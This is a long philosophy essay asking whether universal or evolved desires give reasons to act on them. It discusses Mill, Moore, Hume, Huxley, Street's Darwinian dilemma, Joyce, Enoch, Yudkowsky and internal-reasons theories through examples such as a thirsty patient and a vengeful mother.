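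Millgram (2000), in *Mill's Proof*, argues that critics have badly misunderstood Mill. Mill did call desire "evidence" of what is desirable. On a modest reading, he means that we have to begin with what we desire. We find out what is worth wanting by noticing what we want, just as we find out what there is to see by looking, and we can make mistakes in either case. Moore's objection largely does not apply to this reading, but the reading supports only a weak conclusion, since other evidence can outweigh the evidence of desire.

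Inherited drives have no special standing under Mill's test. Mill observes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, yet people come to want it for its own sake, and it becomes part of their happiness. He thinks the same of virtue, for which he believed there was no original desire at all. So by his test, a desire someone acquired at forty can be as good evidence of what is desirable as thirst. He did exclude what people keep doing merely from habit, which he thought "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". A defender of evolved drives who borrows from Mill would therefore have to explain why persistence over thousands of generations counts in a drive's favour when persistence through habit does not.

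### Shared mistakes

The simplest objection to all these arguments is that everyone could be wrong. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with outward-pointing arrowheads looks shorter than an equally long line with inward-pointing ones. According to *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity*, viewers still see the effect after someone has explained it to them.

Researchers disagree about whether the illusion is universal. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes a study of sixteen groups in which Americans overestimated the difference most and hunter-gatherers hardly saw it. Psychologists attributed this to carpentry, on the theory that rectangular rooms train the eye to misread such figures. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, dispute the claim that culture creates the illusion. *Visual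 attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* supports a middle position. Across four illusions, including this one, the average error was 20.1 per cent among children in urban Germany, 17.7 per cent in urban Japan and 13.9 per cent in rural Cameroon. Watanabe, Nakamura and Fujita reported at *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision* (2019) that budgerigars and pigeons seem to see the illusion as people do, but the bamboo sharks in *The brain creates illusions not just for us* did not see it.

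The objection doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. The lines are equal even where nearly everyone sees them as unequal, and they would still be equal if everyone did. A response that everyone shares can therefore still be wrong.

A defender of universal drives can reasonably reply that we know the eye is wrong about the lines because we can measure them, whereas we can't measure what is worth wanting. This reply is right about some desires and wrong about others. Thirst normally signals that the body needs water, and a doctor can check whether the medicated patient's body does. The patient can also compare what thirst urges with what else she wants and with what she is likely to think tomorrow. These checks are imperfect, but they are enough to show that a drive has misled someone on a particular occasion. They can't settle whether an end such as freedom from pain is worth having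 at all, and on that question Aristotle's challenge to produce something more credible is at its strongest.

### Drives that conflict and people who lack them

A father wakes to find the house on fire and his child asleep at the far end of a smoky corridor. Fear makes him want to run out of the front door, and love makes him want to run down the corridor. Both drives are among the most universal. If acting on a drive were the rational thing to do because everyone has it, he ought to run both ways at once, which is impossible.

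Like the patient's thirst and fear, the father's two drives produce a contradiction. Everyone has both drives, so their universality can't help him choose between them. He could ask what most fathers would do, but then he would be relying on their choices instead of the drives, and most of them might panic.

Cicero's dialogue discusses an ancestor of Torquatus who sentenced his own son to death while commanding a Roman army. Cicero holds that he sacrificed his natural instinct of fatherly affection to the state and his office. Torquatus replies that his ancestor was enforcing discipline in a dangerous war, and so protecting his fellow citizens, on whose safety his own depended. They disagree about the motive, but neither thinks it matters how common it is for fathers to love their sons. Torquatus's general rule for such cases is to give up pleasures for greater ones and to accept pains to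 escape worse ones. Epicureans relied on the instincts of newborns to show what is good, but newborns don't follow this rule.

Common drives are so varied that almost anything a person might do has one behind it. The patient may drink out of thirst or refrain out of fear. Caplan's conquerors plundered out of greed, and Mozes's soldiers died out of loyalty. If acting on any universal drive is rational, all of these people acted rationally, and "rational" no longer separates good choices from bad ones. Moore similarly argued that if everything natural is equally good, ethics as we ordinarily understand it disappears.

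A defender could answer that the word "rational" still rules out acting on acquired desires, such as a ruinous passion for collecting stamps. But a collector may want admiration, as nearly everyone does, so it isn't clear that even he is ruled out. Judging desires by whether they are inherited or acquired also gives the wrong results. It would count the patient who drinks as rational, and might count a person who has learned to love justice as irrational.

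Damage to the hypothalamus, a region of the brain, can abolish thirst, so not everyone has it, and the defender has to appeal to what is normal instead. Moore also argued that being normal can't be what makes a thing good, because the excellence of Socrates or Shakespeare was not normal.

If the defender accepts this but still maintains that thirst is rational because it is normal, it doesn't follow that a woman who never feels thirsty is irrational. A claim about what people with a drive may do implies nothing about people without it. He would need a further premise, that each person ought to want whatever others want, and it is hard to think of an argument for it that doesn't simply praise conformity. That premise would also imply that people who don't want children are irrational.

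The woman without thirst still has excellent reason to drink because her body needs water, and her doctors will probably tell her to drink by the clock. The patient on the drying medicine feels thirsty but doesn't need more water. Her discomfort gives her some reason to take a sip, but not the main reason for drinking, which is that the body needs water to survive.

### What agreement can show

Wide agreement that something is good may still be evidence that it is, and the evidence is stronger if people reached their views separately. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each person gets it right 60 per cent of the time. One person's answer shifts the odds in its favour by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If ten people judge independently and all give the same answer, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. If nine of them copied the tenth, the factor is still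 1.5.

People with the same inherited drive are more like witnesses who copied the same account. They get thirsty because they descend from the same thirsty ancestors, so eight billion thirsty people are closer to one witness than to eight billion independent ones. This is a problem for the argument from evolution, because the more completely evolution explains why everybody has a drive, the less the number of people who have it adds to the evidence that the drive is rational. The drive may still be a reliable guide, but its reliability has to come from something other than how many people share it.

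People's judgments of a drive after living with it and reflecting on it are more nearly independent. The ancient schools argued about almost everything in ethics, yet the Epicureans held that nobody pursues pain for its own sake, and the Stoics, who refused to call pain an evil, agreed that there are adequate grounds for rejecting it. Agreement between people with such different theories is evidence that freedom from pain is worth having. It supports the weak reading for drives whose objects hold up under reflection, but it doesn't give anyone a decisive reason, and it doesn't cover every widespread drive. The conduct of Caplan's conquerors was common, for example, but most of them professed codes that condemned it.

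A shared desire can also set a shared standard. Nearly everyone who comes to a hospital for an operation wants to survive it, so the staff can tell them all not to drink beforehand without asking what each of them wants. People who share an end can advise and criticise one another, and draw up shared rules, in a way that people with nothing in common could not. Mill may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that if nobody acknowledged happiness as an end, nothing could convince anyone that it was one.

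This covers more of practical life than the appeal to evidence does, but it does not examine the shared end, and the standard applies only to people who share that end. It also does not favour every universal drive. The rule against drinking, for example, rests on a desire that almost every patient has, and its purpose is to stop them acting on another common desire.

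## Does knowing why a desire evolved justify it or discredit it?

If a drive's popularity adds little once we know that everyone inherited it from the same ancestors, its defender can appeal to natural selection instead. Critics of evolved drives also appeal to natural selection, but draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose a mother strongly wants to sit up with her feverish son, and just as strongly wants to humiliate a colleague who took credit for her work. Biologists can offer an explanation of each desire. Parents who looked after their children left more descendants, and people who hit back at cheats may have been cheated less often. If both explanations are right and she learns them, it isn't obvious whether she should think better or worse of her desires.

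### From "it evolved" to "there is reason to do it"

The inference in favour of her desires has only one premise:

1. The mother wants to look after her son because that desire raised her ancestors' fitness.
2. So she has a reason to look after her son.

The inference looks better than it is because its conclusion is surely true. If we replace the son with the colleague, the same inference leads from an equally good premise to the conclusion that she has a reason to humiliate him.

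The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the problem with such arguments in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Writers on morality, he noticed, begin with what is the case, about God or human affairs, and then suddenly start telling people what they ought to do. He wrote that an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", and he wanted writers to explain how it could follow from statements that did not contain it. According to *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* (Teehan and diCarlo, 2004), scholars generally take him to mean that nobody can infer a value from facts alone. Such arguments need an additional premise about values, which writers often leave out.

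Premise 1 of the mother's argument is about a cause, but the conclusion is about a reason to act. Hume thought that reasoning connects ideas by seven relations, including resemblance, identity and causation, and "ought" is not one of them. Better evidence for premise 1 would therefore not help establish the conclusion, because a more detailed evolutionary explanation only adds causes.

*Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (Curry, 2006) gives an example from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who argued that we ought not to endanger the human gene pool because our genes came from a common pool and will return to one. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that Wilson needed a further premise, that we ought not to endanger the long-term survival of our genes, which he had neither stated nor defended.

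The mother's argument needs the premise that people have a reason to act on any desire that raised their ancestors' fitness. With that premise, the argument is valid and Hume's objection no longer applies. But the premise also implies that she has a reason to humiliate her colleague. A defender who adopts the weak reading could accept that she has some reason to do it. He would still have to argue for the premise, though, and more biology won't establish it.

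Other bridge premises are easier to defend. In Curry's example, if you want to get to Grand Central Station and the Number 4 train goes there, you ought to take the Number 4. That conclusion depends on what you want as well as on the timetable. Similarly, the mother wants her son to get better, and sitting up with him will help, so she has a reason to do it if wanting something can give a person a reason. However, this argument doesn't rely on natural selection, just as it played no part when a medicine caused the patient's thirst.

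### Spencer, Huxley and Moore

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer made the best-known attempt to base ethics on evolution. He favoured laissez-faire, the policy of leaving people to compete without help or interference from the state. Himmelfarb (2021), in *Evolution and Ethics Revisited*, counts his doctrine as a version of social Darwinism that came before Darwin's theory. As Moore read him, Spencer assumed that evolution always moves toward improvement, so that calling conduct "more evolved" amounts to calling it better.

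Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who had been Darwin's chief public defender, attacked this way of thinking in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. According to Goslee's *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, Huxley had earlier thought that evolution and social progress converged, but came to see the "cosmic process" of evolution as alien to human welfare. He argued in the lecture that society's ethical progress depends "not on imitating the cosmic process" but on combating it. Philosophy Now's *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw* presents the lecture as a reply to Spencer's extreme individualism. Huxley thought laws and moral rules exist to curb the cosmic process and remind individuals of their duty to the community.

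Huxley also thought that people had misunderstood the biology. In an 1890 letter quoted in Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, he complained that the phrase "survival of the fittest" had done harm because many people took "fittest" to mean "best" or "highest". He wrote that natural selection can also lead to degradation, as in parasites that live on the outside of other animals. He asked the same correspondent whether natural selection might have produced state socialism, which he disliked, since bees and ants practise it so thoroughly. If evolution were a guide to politics, a socialist could cite bees as easily as Spencer cited competition.

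Moore's objection is about the meaning of "good". He held that goodness, like yellow, is simple and indefinable. If someone proposes that "good" means "more evolved", we can still ask whether more evolved conduct is good. This seems to be an open question, whereas nobody who understands the words wonders whether bachelors are unmarried. Moore concluded that the two ideas are different, and he called the mistake of identifying them the naturalistic fallacy. The name is misleading because, as Teehan and diCarlo point out, he also accused philosophers of this mistake when they defined goodness by something beyond nature, such as a "true self".

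An evolutionary moralist would have to answer each of these three critics differently. He can satisfy Hume by stating his missing premise, that more evolved conduct is better. Moore would not let him make that premise true by definition, but the moralist could still try to defend it as a substantive claim. Huxley objects that the premise is false, because selection rewards much that is harmful or degraded. To make that moral judgement, Huxley needed a standard other than the direction of evolution.

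Moore's objection is less secure than Hume's. Some philosophers hold that goodness is identical with a natural property, as water is identical with H₂O. "Water" and "H₂O" are different ideas, and for most of history people could sensibly have doubted that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it was. An open question may therefore show only that people have not yet discovered what goodness is.

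Huxley's objection depends on a bleak view of what selection produces. The political scientist Larry Arnhart, on his blog Darwinian Conservatism (2009), complains that Huxley treated people in their natural state as selfish and asocial, which turned morality into a denial of human nature. The mother's love for her son evolved too, and hardly anyone thinks morality requires her to combat it. The biologist George C. Williams was even more severe than Huxley. In *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, he argued that what is the case in the living world normally ought not to be, and called this the antithesis of the naturalistic fallacy. This rule for assessing desires has the same fault as Spencer's, because it treats the mother's love and her vindictiveness alike. The word "normally" allows exceptions, but Williams would need something besides their origin to identify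 them.

### Do critics overuse the charge of fallacy?

Curry found eight mistakes that writers call "the naturalistic fallacy", including moving from facts to values, assuming that whatever is natural is good, and substituting explanation for justification. He argues that none of them refutes his own view, which updates Hume's theory of morality with evolutionary biology. He holds that values are what our evolved motivational systems aim at, and that moral values are the aims of the systems that evolved for cooperation. This is a theory of what values are, and it doesn't infer from facts about evolution that people ought to do whatever evolution favoured.

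Curry's theory doesn't support the mother's argument. He agrees that it is a mistake to say, for example, that it is acceptable for men to be promiscuous because they are naturally so. He holds that all moral values are natural, but not that everything natural is moral. He adds that, to a naturalist, every possible state of the universe is equally natural, so being natural can't distinguish good from bad. His bridge premise is that a passion is moral if it promotes the common good. The mother can apply this test without knowing any biology. It is also unclear whether her revenge would pass, because Curry includes punishing cheats and taking revenge among the behaviours that theories of cooperation explain.

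Curry compares goodness with sweetness to answer the complaint that explaining a value doesn't justify it. People evolved to find sugary food sweet because sugar is a good source of energy. Once we accept this, it makes no sense to ask whether sugar is *really* sweet, and Curry thinks it makes no more sense to ask whether the things our moral sentiments approve of are really good. He also quotes Hume's observation that justifications come to an end. In Hume's example, a man exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't give any reason why he hates pain.

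But a diabetic can agree that a cake is sweet and still ask whether to eat it. The mother can also agree that she wants revenge, and that her ancestors' success explains why, and still ask whether to take it. Curry could reply that she can ask this only by appealing to other desires, such as the wish not to be cruel. He may be right, but then an evolved desire is still open to criticism.

Teehan and diCarlo agree with the critics that nobody can argue from "X is the natural function of Y" to "one ought to do X". They discuss a 1984 article in which the philosopher Michael Levin called homosexuality abnormal because it uses parts of the body for what they aren't for. Levin tried to bridge this gap by claiming that nature makes creatures enjoy what is good for them, so people will be happier if they use their bodies as evolution shaped them to be used. Teehan and diCarlo reply that some men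 do not find sex with women rewarding, and that for them, concern for happiness would count against following the supposed function. They also note that Levin made an exception for celibate priests, who neglect the same function. Levin's argument rests on happiness, and he uses evolution only to support a generalisation about what makes people happy, which is false of many people.

Teehan and diCarlo base their proposal on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey. On this view, the universe contains creatures with needs and interests, and things that satisfy or frustrate them, but no property of goodness. Dewey thought that people deliberate when their interests clash with their circumstances, and that calling an act good means judging that it will resolve the situation. Evolutionary research can then contribute to moral judgement, as medicine does, by showing what people need and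 how their emotions work.

Teehan and diCarlo's bridge premise is that whatever resolves such a situation is good. This seems too broad, since humiliating the colleague might resolve the mother's situation very well. They would have her ask whether it does so by frustrating other significant interests, but she would first have to decide which interests are significant and how much her colleague's count. Biology might help her predict how he will react, but it won't settle how much his reaction matters.

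### From "it evolved" to "don't trust it"

Other people think that the mother should trust her desires less once she knows where they came from.

1. The mother wants to look after her son because that desire raised her ancestors' fitness.
2. So she should not trust the desire.

This inference also needs a bridge premise, because facts about what caused a value do not by themselves establish that we should not trust it, just as they do not establish that we have a reason to act on it. The usual premise is that we should not trust a value if the process that produced it did not depend on whether it was correct. An argument that a judgement loses support once we see what caused it is called a debunking argument. The premise is plausible in some cases. For example, if a man learns that a hypnotist planted his conviction that his brother is a thief, he should stop relying on it until he has other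 evidence.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses a similar idea against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, or what there is reason to do, do not depend on anyone's attitudes, even those people would have after careful reflection. Street argues that realists have no good account of how natural selection is related to these truths.

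Street first argues that selection has greatly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to judge that they have reason to do what promotes their survival, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have reason to shun or punish someone who deliberately harmed them. The opposite judgements are possible, but a creature that saw danger as a reason to do something would run off cliffs and leave few descendants. Selection influenced our values indirectly, by acting on older tendencies, which chimpanzees seem to share, to feel that a situation calls for a certain response. Street doubts that a considered judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you" is itself heritable, since people who disagree about it probably differ in culture or upbringing. People can reflect on their evolved tendencies and reject them, but if we had evolved more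 like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, our considered moral views would probably be very different.

Suppose a realist says that natural selection is unrelated to the truth about value. Then our value judgements could match that truth only by luck, and most of them are probably mistaken. The realist may answer that people can correct their values, because they have been reflecting on them for centuries. Street replies that people can test one value judgement only against others, and selection influenced those too, so they may be just as mistaken.

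The realist may instead say that selection tracked the truth. On this view, our ancestors benefited from recognising what they had reason to do, so selection favoured the ability to recognise it. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, which she calls the adaptive link account. On that account, the judgement that one should care for one's child links a circumstance to a useful response, rather like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface. Ancestors who made the judgement looked after their children and so left more of them, whether or not the judgement was true.

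Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because we can see why an animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to see what would happen to an animal that missed an independent truth about value. And it explains more, including people's tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Ancestors with this tendency gave most of their help to relatives and to people likely to return it. On the tracking account, people would have this tendency because outsiders really do matter less, a view many people now reject.

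Realists who identify value with something natural seem better placed to defend tracking. Sterelny and Fraser, for example, argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation and about what supports or undermines it. Knowing such facts was clearly useful to our ancestors, who needed to work out who would keep a bargain. This would vindicate some moral beliefs, though Sterelny and Fraser don't claim to vindicate morality fully. Street replies that we need some way of telling which natural facts are the moral ones. We rely on our existing moral judgements to do this, so we then have to ask how selection shaped those judgements. If moral facts are supposed to be identical to certain natural facts whatever anyone's attitudes are, her dilemma applies again.

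Pain seems a difficult case for Street because it is hard to believe that its badness depends on anyone's attitude to it. She imagines a patient whose drugs make him enjoy a sensation that used to be painful. If the sensation still counts as pain, it seems odd to insist that he has a reason to stop it. If it no longer counts as pain because he no longer minds it, then minding it was part of what made it bad. She concludes that either way, the badness of pain depends on how creatures respond to it.

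Street finds the conclusion that our values are worthless far-fetched, and uses this as a reason to give up realism. In her view, value comes from the attitudes of creatures that value things, so natural selection's role in causing an attitude doesn't discredit it. The mother can accept everything Street says about selection and go on looking after her son.

### Usefulness and truth

The philosopher Richard Joyce is willing to accept the sceptical conclusion about morality. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a set of Harvard University lecture notes, divides his argument into three steps. Joyce first gives an evolutionary account of where moral concepts, feelings and judgements come from. He then argues that this account leaves our moral judgements unjustified. Finally, he adds further considerations and concludes that these judgements are probably false. Natural selection,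 in his words, has given us a tendency "to invest the world with values that it does not contain."

Moral thinking's usefulness to our ancestors doesn't show that it was right about anything, because a belief can be useful without being true. Horn, in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, contrasts moral judgement with the perception of predators. An animal that wrongly thinks a predator is chasing it wastes energy, and one that fails to notice a real predator may die, so accurate perception helps it survive. But believing that parents ought to care for their children would have been just as adaptive even if parents were really obliged to kill them.

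Holding a conviction multiplies the odds that it is true by the probability of holding it if it is true, divided by the probability of holding it if it is false. If a lookout reports a leopard on 90 per cent of the occasions when there is one and on 1 per cent of the occasions when there isn't, his report multiplies the odds of a leopard by 0.90/0.01, or 90. Now suppose selection was 99 per cent likely to make people believe that their children matter, whether or not they do. The factor is 0.99/0.99, or 1, so the belief leaves the odds unchanged. If Joyce is right about the evolutionary history, then, the strength of a moral conviction is no evidence that it is true. But the history isn't evidence that the conviction is false either, so Joyce needs his further considerations to show that moral judgements are probably false.

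Joyce and Street may also be wrong about the evolutionary history. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions the hypotheses each relies on and tentatively suggests that no plausible alternative would support their arguments. Street partly allows for this by making her argument conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes. The doubt is less serious for hunger and the fear of death, because the case that natural selection shaped them is much stronger than the case that it shaped any particular moral judgement.

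### Enoch's reply to the debunkers

The philosopher David Enoch is a realist who accepts that selection influenced our values and denies that it tracked the truth. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that our judgements could be fairly reliable all the same. His argument is roughly this:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection pushed people towards judging that what promotes survival is good.
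3. So the judgements that selection favoured tend to be true, although it did not favour them for being true.

As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains, people usually account for a match between two sets of facts by saying that one causes or constitutes the other. Enoch thinks that truths about value cause nothing and do not depend on what people believe, so he appeals to a third factor instead. Low pressure, for example, explains both a falling barometer and a storm, though neither causes the other. Enoch's third factor is survival. Because survival is good, there is reason to feed a child, and because it is connected with reproductive success, people evolved to believe that there is.

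Someone defending evolved drives could also use Enoch's first premise as a bridge premise. If survival is good, we have some reason to act on hunger and the fear of death, which usually promote it. But the reason is not a decisive one, because the premise is only that survival is "somewhat good". Selection also favours survival only so far as it helps to spread genes, so the premise doesn't support drives that spread genes but make survival less likely. It supports the mother's wish for revenge only if revenge makes her or her family safer.

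Horn objects that Enoch assumes what is in dispute. Selection would have given us the belief that survival is good whether or not it was true, so anyone who takes the debunking argument seriously must already doubt that belief. Using it to show that our values are reliable is therefore circular.

A defender of Enoch can reply that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight, and we don't conclude that sight is unreliable. But the best explanation of how sight evolved includes the fact that seeing accurately helped animals survive, whereas the best explanation of why people value survival doesn't include the fact that survival is good. The charge of circularity therefore seems fair if Enoch is trying to persuade someone who doubts that survival is good. His argument works better as a reply to the charge that realism has to make our reliability about value a miracle. If survival is good,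 much of the match between our values and the truth is easy to understand, although Enoch concedes that it is still lucky that selection favoured something good.

The debunkers have a similar difficulty. Horn points out that to show that selection led people away from the truth about value, someone would need to know some of those truths to compare with what people believe. Horn thinks a serious possibility of distortion is enough to cause trouble. But Street suspects that her dilemma applies to reasons for belief as well as reasons for action. If so, the debunkers' own bridge premise, about when to stop trusting a judgement, is open to doubt too.

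### Using some evolved values to criticise others

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described facing this problem as a teenager in *Rebelling Within Nature*, a July 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. After reading about evolutionary psychology, he decided that the emotions evolution had produced were distortions he should correct. He tried to get past the desires to help only his own family or nation and to help in ways that win approval. But he kept the basic desire to help people, although it had evolved too. When he asked himself why people mattered at all, he could say only that it seemed like one of the best guesses.

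He later realised that he could never have finished the job. The feeling that evolution is not enough to justify an emotion is itself a product of evolution. If you try to throw out everything evolution supplied, you will, in his words, "unwind your unwinders." His example of successful rebellion is Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine. If Salk had to fight laziness, which evolved to save energy, he fought it with other evolved feelings, such as friendship towards humanity or a wish for fame.

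Yudkowsky concludes that an emotion's origin is neither a reason to keep it nor a reason to reject it. Someone who wants to know whether motherly love is good should judge what it does by everything else she cares about. Street likewise says that we can assess values only by means of other values. She thinks this prevents us from reaching truths independent of all our attitudes. Yudkowsky thinks judging values by other values is the ordinary way to criticise an emotion, and that people can start from the values they have and improve them.

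One reader of the post asked how Yudkowsky could then rank one basic moral concern above another. People care about fairness, preventing harm, loyalty, authority and purity, and if having a concern is enough to make it legitimate, these all seem equally legitimate. Yudkowsky can answer that each person should give up whatever fits worst with the rest of her values. But people who begin with very different values may still end up with different ones, and he had not yet given a reason to think any of them mistaken.

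He is also a little too quick to advise judging an emotion by its effects and not its source, because knowing the source can help people predict the effects. Horn gives the example of our taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped people survive when food was scarce and now leads many to heart disease. Someone who wants to stay healthy can learn from this history that a craving for cake is poor evidence that she needs to eat. Her wish to be healthy is the bridge premise. Without that wish, or another reason to care about her health, the same history would give her no reason to skip the cake.

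The same holds for the feeling that outsiders matter less than members of one's own group. People may take this feeling for an insight, but if they would have had it whether or not outsiders mattered less, it is not evidence, and they need some other reason to treat outsiders worse. Many people look for one and find only reasons against, such as the thought that outsiders suffer just as much. The evolutionary history removes one consideration in favour of the bias, but the case against it also depends on other values.

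The mother, too, can no longer treat the strength of a feeling as proof that she ought to act on it. That makes little difference to whether she should sit up with her son, because he is ill and frightened and wants her there. If she still thinks she should humiliate her colleague, she will need a reason other than the strength of her desire.

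## Does wanting something give a reason to do it?

The strength of the mother's desire to humiliate her colleague doesn't prove that she ought to act on it. But many philosophers think that wanting something gives a person some reason to pursue it, however she came to want it. If they are right, a defender of evolved drives can argue that people have reasons to act on these drives simply because they have the drives, without claiming that natural selection justifies them.

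In *Rationality and Reasons*, Derek Parfit (2001) describes desire-based theories, on which all of a person's reasons for action come from her own desires or aims. He defends a value-based theory, on which they come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. He thinks most people accept a desire-based theory, and that economists and other social scientists often build one into their definition of rationality.

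Somebody slams into a man's back on a crowded railway platform. He turns, sees a teenage boy and wants to hit him. The urge to hit back is plausibly an evolved drive, and nobody had to teach it to him. The theories disagree about whether the urge gives him any reason to hit the boy.

### Hume and Williams

Hume argued that desires and other passions cannot in themselves be contrary to reason. Reason deals with what is true or false, and he thought passions are neither, because unlike beliefs they don't represent the world. Being angry, on his view, no more represents something than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. A passion can be called unreasonable only when a false belief goes with it, for example that something exists when it doesn't, or that a plan will work when it won't. Hume even held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to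 a scratch on one's finger.

Hume thought that a passion can neither conflict with reason nor agree with it. His view seems to put evolved drives beyond rational criticism, but it doesn't support the claim that they are rational.

Bernard Williams gave the desire-based view its most influential modern form in *Internal and external reasons*. He starts from a model he calls "sub-Humean" because Hume's own views were more complex. On this model, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would serve one of his desires. Williams shows that this is too simple with the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic but mistakes petrol for gin (Shaw retells it with beer). Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that this man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. So a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong about what would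 satisfy it.

The man on the platform may be making a similar mistake. If the boy tripped over a suitcase, and the man wants to hit him only because he thinks the boy shoved him on purpose, the man has no reason to hit him.

Williams also counts loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to value things as motives, along with ordinary desires. In his later wording, a person has a reason to do something only if there is "a sound deliberative route" to it from the motives he already has. Deliberation can mean working out the most convenient way to get something, fitting two aims into one day, or deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more. It can also mean imagining an outcome so vividly that he stops wanting it. If the man pictures the boy falling backwards onto the track, he may lose the desire to hit him, and then he no longer has that reason to do it. For Williams, a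 person can have a reason to do something even when he has stronger reasons not to.

Williams's view supports the weak reading, on which an evolved drive gives some reason to act, but only for drives that survive this kind of reflection. It supports the same claim about a passion for stamps. It also has an awkward consequence for people who lack a drive. Williams considers someone who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. If his indifference isn't due to a false belief, and nothing else he cares about would lead him to want the medicine, Williams concludes that he has no reason, in this sense, to take it. Williams adds that we can seldom be sure that anyone is in this position. The woman who never feels thirsty is not in it as long as she wants to live.

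### Why reasons might have to start from motives

Williams contrasts internal reasons, which depend on a person's motives, with external reasons, which would apply whatever the person's motives were. In his example, taken from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of clear thinking would change that. If his family still insist that he has a reason to enlist, they must mean an external one.

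Williams argues that such claims are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. The mere existence of an external reason can't explain his enlisting, since it would exist even if he had no motive to enlist. He would have to come to believe in it.
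3. Believing in it would give him a new motive, and he would have to acquire it by deliberating correctly, not by giving way to a stirring speech.
4. But deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If they lead to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If they don't, he can't reach the new motive by deliberation.

Step 4 is the most disputed. A value-based theorist can reply that someone may deliberate correctly by coming to see that a consideration matters, even if nothing he cared about before led him to see it. Williams himself sees no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. Philosophers also disagree about how to read the argument. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* describes four versions of the usual reading, finds weaknesses in each and proposes another.

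Owen Wingrave's family argue much as the defender of evolved drives does, since they also appeal to what someone's ancestors did. The difference is that most people want to eat and stay alive, whereas Owen doesn't want to be a soldier. But on Williams's view, people have a reason to eat because they want to, and what their ancestors did adds nothing to that reason, just as the Wingraves' record gives Owen no reason to become a soldier.

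### Schroeder and Street

People deciding what to do seldom think about their own desires; someone going to a party thinks about the music and the guests. Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) offers a desire-based theory of reasons that allows for this. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something he desires. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Ronnie's reason is the dancing, and his love of dancing is the background condition that makes it a reason for him.

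This theory implies that people have a great many reasons. Cars contain iron, which people need, so anyone who wants to be healthy seems to have some reason to eat their car. Schroeder accepts this, but says the reason is so weak that mentioning it would be misleading. He also denies that a stronger desire always makes a weightier reason. So he can agree that the man on the platform has a reason to hit the boy, but say that it may have almost no weight, however furious the man is.

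Street's positive theory, which she calls constructivism, starts from what a person already values. On this view, something is a reason for him if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny in light of the facts and his other judgements about reasons. The man may feel that the shove is a reason to hit back. But if he also thinks that adults shouldn't hit children, and that he always regrets losing his temper, that feeling may not survive. Street's standard therefore rules out more than the sub-Humean model does, but it is still entirely internal to him.

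*Street 06* (2018), one of a series of blog posts on Street's work, points out that people also acquire ends during their lives. An animal that has been sick after eating a plant comes to dislike the plant's smell for its own sake. Natural selection presumably shaped this kind of learning too, and the post concludes that evolved ends ultimately provide the reasons for encouraging or discouraging acquired ones. Evolved desires are then harder to treat as a special class, since nearly every desire would come partly from evolution. On Street's constructivism the distinction doesn't matter, because any desire, inherited or not, counts according to how well it fits with the rest of what the person values.

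### Mud, radios and hunger

Critics of these theories doubt that a desire can give anyone a reason by itself. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If we ask what he wants it for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thought we wouldn't understand him until he told us what seemed desirable about it. Even an odd answer would do, such as that he enjoys the smell.

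Warren Quinn described a man who feels driven to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or to avoid silence. His drive explains why he turns the radios on, but it doesn't seem to give him any reason to. Quinn concluded, as *Good Things* in the London Review of Books reports, that desires in themselves cannot be reasons, and that only judgements of value can. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that evolved drives justify action just by being drives. The urge to hit back is much older and more common than the urge to turn on radios, but neither its age nor how common it is seems to make it a reason to act.

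Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, reply that Quinn's example leaves out too much. If the man's arm just shoots out whenever he passes a radio, he no more wants to turn it on than people want to blink. But if he looks for radios, plans how to reach them and objects when someone gets in his way, he does want to turn them on, just as a baby wants its mother to cuddle it without thinking that cuddling is good. If he also kept thinking that it would be nice if all radios were on, that would only add an obsession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) raises a similar puzzle about rats, which seem to want to get away from cats although they probably have no idea of goodness.

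This reply is convincing about what desires are, and it matters here because people share many of their drives with babies and rats. But it doesn't show that the radio man has a reason to turn on radios. If turning them on would bring him relief, as a critic of Quinn might say, then the relief seems to be the reason, rather than his desire.

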